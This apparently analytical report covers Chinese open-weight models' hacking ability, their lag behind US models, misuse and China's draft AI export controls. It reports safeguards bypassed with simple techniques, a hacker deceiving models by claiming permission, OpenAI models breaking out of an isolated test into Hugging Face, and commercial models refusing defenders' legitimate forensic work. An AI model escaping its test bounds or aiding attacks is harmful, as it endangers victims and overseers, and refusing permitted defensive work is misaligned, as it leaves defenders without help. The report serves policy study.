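The first test, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and scores how far it gets towards a full attack. Kimi K3 scored 32%. Shen (2026) reported in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that GLM-5.2, the strongest open model until then, scored 24% and the top US models averaged 76.2%. The worst outcome for a victim is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. Kimi K3 achieved it on none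 of the 41 flaws, while the best models achieved it on an average of 20.

The second test was a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It finished the attack once in ten attempts, while the two best closed models finished it six and seven times. The testers concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once someone had given it access.

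The simulated network in these tests had no defenders watching it, so it was easier to attack than a real one. The testers also switched off the American models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer of those models would get less hacking help than the testers did. Kimi K3's overall rating is based only on ExploitBench.

Within weeks GLM-5.3 overtook it. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 produced working exploits in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time with simple techniques that failed against the protected Claude models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has argued for restricting such models, but other testers also rated GLM-5.3 highly. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology called it the most capable open-weight model yet for cyber tasks, about four months behind leading American systems.

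GLM-5.3 performs less well on longer attacks. According to AsiaOne, it completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once in tests by the security firm Irregular, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a different assessment. AISI had seen a similar pattern in GLM-5.2, which was about four months behind closed models on short tasks and nearly seven on simulated networks. CAISI also found GLM-5.2's hacking skill comparable to that of a closed model from four months earlier. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's combined measure.

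So the lag is probably between four and seven months, down from the six to ten that AISI measured through most of 2025. Epoch AI found a similar lag for AI in general, averaging four months in early 2026. A lag of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability when the best models improve suddenly, as they did with Mythos. AISI warns against extending its results to other skills, so they don't show how far open models trail in, say, helping with biological weapons.

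### Running the models, and misusing them

Downloading a model is easier than running it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot recommends running it on at least 64 AI chips, so very few individual criminals could run it. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, which take up 320 gigabytes when stored at one byte each. That fits on a single rented server with eight 80-gigabyte chips.

An attacker can also pay a hosting company to run the model. AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, a long simulated attack would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, against about $85 with the older Claude models it used for comparison. Hosts can monitor and ban customers, so the largest open models are slightly easier to control than the argument implies. This protection weakens as smaller models, which attackers can more easily run themselves, catch up.

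Criminals seem to be using open models. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre described "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, as CyberScoop reported in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers had paired automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to models. The timing fits the release of GLM-5.3, but because resold access also played a part, it is hard to tell how much of the rise would have happened without open weights. The agency also found that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not of a new kind, and said good security practice would stop nearly all of them.

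Attackers have also used closed models successfully. Uren describes a hacker in Addis Ababa who broke into at least 14 companies with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. He told the models that he had permission, and they flagged a total of ten violations in more than 1,000 sessions. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding agent against about 30 organisations. These cases weaken the contrast between open and closed models, but they involve models that anyone could buy, so they don't show that keeping a model off the market, as Anthropic did with Mythos, achieves nothing.

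### What defenders gain

Open models also help the targets of cyberattacks. The best example is from July 2026, when OpenAI models, running with reduced safeguards in a test meant to be isolated, broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Hugging Face's staff needed to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder. They first tried commercial models, which refused because the material contained real attack commands. They finished the job by running GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model, on their own machines, which also kept sensitive evidence in-house.

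Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, says that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. The Next Web reports that Henry Papadatos, of the non-profit SaferAI, considers this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. An experiment by Epoch AI supports his worry about speed. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) had GLM-5.3 analyze Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working attacks on six versions of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each.

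The Hugging Face case is good evidence that refusals can hurt defenders, but publishing dangerous models is not the only remedy. Commey suggests providers could offer identified emergency responders a special mode, with isolated workspaces and careful logs. That would help a large company or a national response team more than it would help a volunteer who maintains free software, the kind of defender Z.ai says it has in mind.

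### Chips, distillation and the size of the lag

If Chinese laboratories keep up partly by using American models and foreign chips, the United States can influence how long they take to produce a comparable model. The argument leaves out this possibility by treating the model's arrival as outside anyone's control.

Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models, which China's Commerce Ministry denied in July. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation might explain Kimi K3's weakness at hacking. This is plausible because a model trained on another's answers learns little about tasks the other refuses to do. Withholding a model would then have the second benefit of preventing others from distilling it, since they could not query it.

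GLM-5.3 is evidence against relying on blocking distillation. According to Axios, Z.ai improved the model's hacking by letting it practise on cyber tasks in controlled environments. A company can do that without access to Mythos. Distillation may have made Chinese models cheaper to build or better overall, but blocking it would probably not have kept hacking ability from spreading for long.

Chip controls look more effective. About 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart and colleagues, and Chinese companies have made up some of the difference by renting computing power abroad. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses that access entirely, according to unnamed sources in a Business Times report, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model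 development* (2026).

A Moonshot model released five months behind the frontier would be 11 months behind when its successor arrived if releases were six months apart, and 17 months behind if they were a year apart. Other Chinese companies would fill some of the gap between Moonshot's releases unless they too depended on rented foreign chips. Z.ai, for example, released GLM-5.3 about two months after GLM-5.2.

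Amodei's conclusion therefore holds up better than Uren's claim that the battle is unwinnable, but only for models that China has yet to train. Chip controls cannot stop GLM-5.3 from spreading, because other people already have copies of it. The remote-access rule is also too new to have affected any release.

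## China's own controls on exporting AI models

The Chinese government, unlike the US government, can stop a Chinese company from publishing a model's weights. On 16 October 2026 it proposed adding large AI models to its list of export-controlled technologies, which would give it a formal way to block a release. But the draft would allow most open releases almost automatically.

### From private talks to a public draft

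By July 2026 the Commerce Ministry was consulting Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai (Zhipu) about limiting foreign access to their technology. OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips* summarises the account of two people involved. Officials discussed limiting foreign users' downloads of model weights and overseas transfers of important training data, though foreigners could still have used the models as a service. They also wanted to keep Western companies from acquiring China's advanced technology and best start-ups.

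The talks had begun in June, and the options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls*. People in the industry reportedly warned regulators about tighter controls, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology*.

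Meta's takeover of the start-up Manus seems to have strongly influenced the policy. Manus, which had built a popular AI agent (a system that plans and carries out tasks by itself), moved its headquarters and core staff from China to Singapore in mid-2025. That December, Meta announced that it would buy the company for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Chinese regulators opened an investigation within two weeks and prohibited the deal in April 2026, and Manus announced in August that it was independent again. Rong (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, describes the case as an important push towards the new controls.

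Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, reported in *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* that the ministries began drafting in the first half of 2026 and adjusted some technical criteria as the industry changed. Two lawyers who took part told Yuyuan Tantian that the published draft reflected many of the companies' concerns. The draft was much milder than the strictest option reported in the summer, which is consistent with the lawyers' description, though a state-linked account has reason to describe the consultation as smooth.

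### What the draft would control

Announcement No. 48, from the Commerce Ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology, would add 40 technologies to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted technology exports: 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and 5 in biomedicine. Companies may not export prohibited technologies and need a licence to export restricted ones. The catalogue falls under China's foreign-trade law. The Export Control Law separately covers certain goods and technologies with both civilian and military uses, as Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI 企业出海（三）*.

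According to Rong, a large model would become restricted if it met any one of three tests:

- its training took at least 10²⁶ operations;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- its capability ranks among the world's top ten.

A model would also be restricted if its developer trained it on "important data", and prohibited if the developer used "core data". Both are categories in China's data-security law, and core data is the more sensitive. These rules would apply regardless of a model's size, so a small model trained on such data could face a stricter rule than a large one trained on public text.

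The parameter test would cover Kimi K3 but not GLM-5.3, which is much smaller and much better at hacking. GLM-5.3 may well fall below the computing threshold too. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text, so a model with GLM-5.3's 320 billion parameters would need about 52 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ operations. It would need more if only some of its parameters were active for each token, as in many large models. The remaining test, based on rankings, is awkward to apply to a new release because a company must seek its licence before export, and public rankings usually come afterwards.

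The draft also has separate entries for hacking. It would prohibit exports of technology for generating and mutating malicious code with AI, and restrict exports of technology for finding software flaws with AI. General models can now do both, so the effect of these entries depends largely on whether officials apply them to such models or only to specialised tools.

Export restrictions would apply to agents that can, for instance, break a task into at least 20 steps with at least 80% accuracy and carry out those steps with 90% success. Exports of high-performing agents built mainly for defence, critical information infrastructure or core government work would be prohibited. Restrictions would also cover technology for clusters of 10,000 or more AI processors and the designs of advanced chips, but not finished chips.

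### How open releases would work

Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) reported on the first evening that the draft controls would exempt models already released openly, and that future open releases could get automatic licences. The Commerce Ministry's published answers to questions support that account, although some early commentary called the draft an "AI ban". In those answers, the ministry also distinguishes between moving a model abroad and letting foreigners use one that stays with its developer.

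| How a company supplies a restricted model abroad | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Through an API, app, website or online software service | No export licence |
| As a lightweight version running on a user's own device | No export licence |
| By publishing new weights | Automatic licence |
| By installing it on the company's own cloud servers abroad | Automatic licence available |
| By installing it on a foreign customer's servers | Ordinary licence |

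Weights that are already public fall outside the catalogue. For new ones, the ministry promises a "basically" immediate process once a company files (即报即出, roughly "declare and export"). Publishing a restricted model would therefore require an export licence, which would usually be easy to get, though "basically" leaves officials some room to delay. Licences cover only restricted technology, so a company apparently couldn't publish a model trained on core data.

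A foreign bank or ministry that wants to run a Chinese model on its own servers would thus find it easier to use an open one. If it wanted a closed model such as Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, which Rong says has more than 2 trillion parameters, Baidu would need an ordinary licence to install it there.

### Registration since October

Part of the system is already in force. Until the revised catalogue takes effect, companies must register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for foreign use or pass control of it to a foreign owner. The Commerce Ministry can add other cases. Companies must report who will receive the technology, where, for what purpose and at what price, and must register exports begun but not finished by 16 October. The announcement doesn't list open release among these cases, but an open licence permits foreign use.

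On 22 October Yuyuan Tantian reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had registered and completed the formalities for open release and overseas licensing. It didn't name the models. English-language reports often described this as approval. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) quoted a translation saying the companies had "obtained" rights. It also noted that neither had immediately answered Reuters' request for comment. The Chinese report, however, says only that the companies completed the formalities, and Announcement No. 48 describes registration as a duty to supply information. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) pointed out that foreigners had been using DeepSeek's models long before the registration.

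If the post is accurate, both companies finished within six days of the announcement. This is good evidence that the interim rule imposes little burden, but weaker evidence of how officials would treat a model that worried them.

GLM-5.3 did not need to go through this process because Z.ai released its weights about seven weeks before registration began, although the headline of EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) suggests the two events were simultaneous. Moonshot uploaded Kimi K3's weights even earlier, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing signals tiered governance of open weight models*. A Kimi successor of the same size would need registration if Moonshot published it after 16 October, and an automatic licence once the catalogue takes effect.

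The public comment period closed on 15 November. As of 5 December, the ministries do not appear to have issued a final catalogue, so the registration rule still applies. The announcement set no date for the final version.

### Openness, control or know-how

Yuyuan Tantian presents the draft as proof that Beijing is still committed to openness. It points out that the ministry wrote more about what the rules don't cover than about what they do. The automatic licences support this interpretation, as does the ministry's promise that most AI technology will remain free to export.

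The draft would also let the government tighten controls later without building a new system, because officials could refuse or delay the licences required to publish restricted models. China's public promises would not prevent this. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* argues that Xi's phrase "open source" is vague enough to let Beijing withdraw models from the offer. Yuyuan Tantian says the system should let regulators identify and stop transfers that endanger national security.

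Rong's explanation is that China has begun to put "technology sovereignty" first. On this reading, the draft mainly protects know-how, and its details fit that purpose better than they fit safety. Publishing a model's weights would get an automatic licence, even though anyone, including criminals, could then use the model. Installing a closed model for one identified foreign customer would need an ordinary licence. This difference would be strange if the main aim were to prevent misuse, but it makes sense if China fears another acquisition like that of Manus. A company's buyer can get its engineers, data, code and unpublished methods, most of which published weights don't reveal.

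Beijing has used the catalogue this way before. In 2020, while Washington was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok, the ministries added recommendation technology to it, which gave Beijing a say over any sale. The solar entries in the new draft also seem meant more to protect an industrial lead than to respond to danger, although the ministry cites solar power's uses in defence and space. The ban on exporting malicious-code technology is harder to explain as industrial policy, so safety is probably a real motive for that entry and a weaker one for the rest.

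### What might change Beijing's mind

*Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) predates the draft by two months but gives the most useful account of when the government might refuse a licence. Webster argues that Beijing could already stop a company from releasing weights, by legal or other means, so it must have found the risks acceptable when it allowed the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. He thinks Beijing has not decided how to balance openness against control, and Xi called for both in his July speech.

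Webster doubts the common prediction that Beijing will act once open models help dissidents. Anyone trying to reach many people on Chinese platforms faces identity checks and surveillance, with or without AI. The models also have some political discipline built into their weights, and running the strongest ones at full capacity can take millions of dollars' worth of hardware. A movement strong enough to overcome these obstacles would threaten the Party anyway.

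Cyberattacks on Chinese interests are a more plausible trigger for controls, in his view, though evidently they had not yet been enough to bring them about. Mark Witzke, a scholar of US-China technology policy, makes a similar point about both cyber and biological risks. He told Shen (2026), for *China weighs open-weight AI's security risks against national tech innovation strategy*, that as open models approach the abilities of Mythos, China "may make the same calculation as the US".

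Z.ai published GLM-5.3, a stronger hacking model, less than two weeks after Webster's article, and Beijing didn't stop it. Either Beijing's threshold for intervening is higher than some analysts expected, or officials hadn't yet understood what the model could do. The draft's two hacking entries, published seven weeks later, suggest that officials are at least thinking about the risk Webster identified. A serious attack that used a Chinese open model against a Chinese hospital network or power grid would probably matter more to them than another test score.

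### The charge of inconsistency

China condemns American export controls on AI while drafting its own, which leaves it open to the charge of inconsistency. The Commerce Ministry responds that all major economies control sensitive technologies, that China has revised its export-control catalogue repeatedly since 2001, and that the changes target no particular country. It says they aim to prevent loss of control and "improper" diffusion while protecting normal exchange. Cui Fan, a trade professor quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), adds that other countries restrict China's research while trying to extract its technology, so China needs to stop them from "cherry-picking" its best work.

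Yuyuan Tantian argues that Washington sorts countries by how far it trusts them, citing the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule, while China sets measurable limits on the technology itself. This is partly right. China's model thresholds apply whatever the destination, and the ministry's test is whether technology leaves China. Nothing in China's approach resembles the American claim over chips already in Malaysia. Beijing also would not restrict API access, whereas Washington did so in its June directive to Anthropic.

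But the draft is less neutral than that defence suggests. The ministry promises easier exports for capacity building and technology sharing among members of WAICO, so membership would affect how a country is treated. The 10²⁶ threshold is the same as in the AI Diffusion Rule, which also exempted published weights. Like the American controls, the three model tests measure power rather than harm, which makes it harder for Beijing to accuse Washington of stretching national security too far.

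The rules on computing clusters are the hardest to reconcile with China's offer to developing countries. A Chinese company that builds and runs its own data centre abroad would get an automatic licence. But Rong says a Chinese company selling a complete centre of 10,000 or more AI processors to a buyer in Southeast Asia or the Middle East would have to apply for permission. The American chip rules similarly favour American-owned data centres in Brazil.
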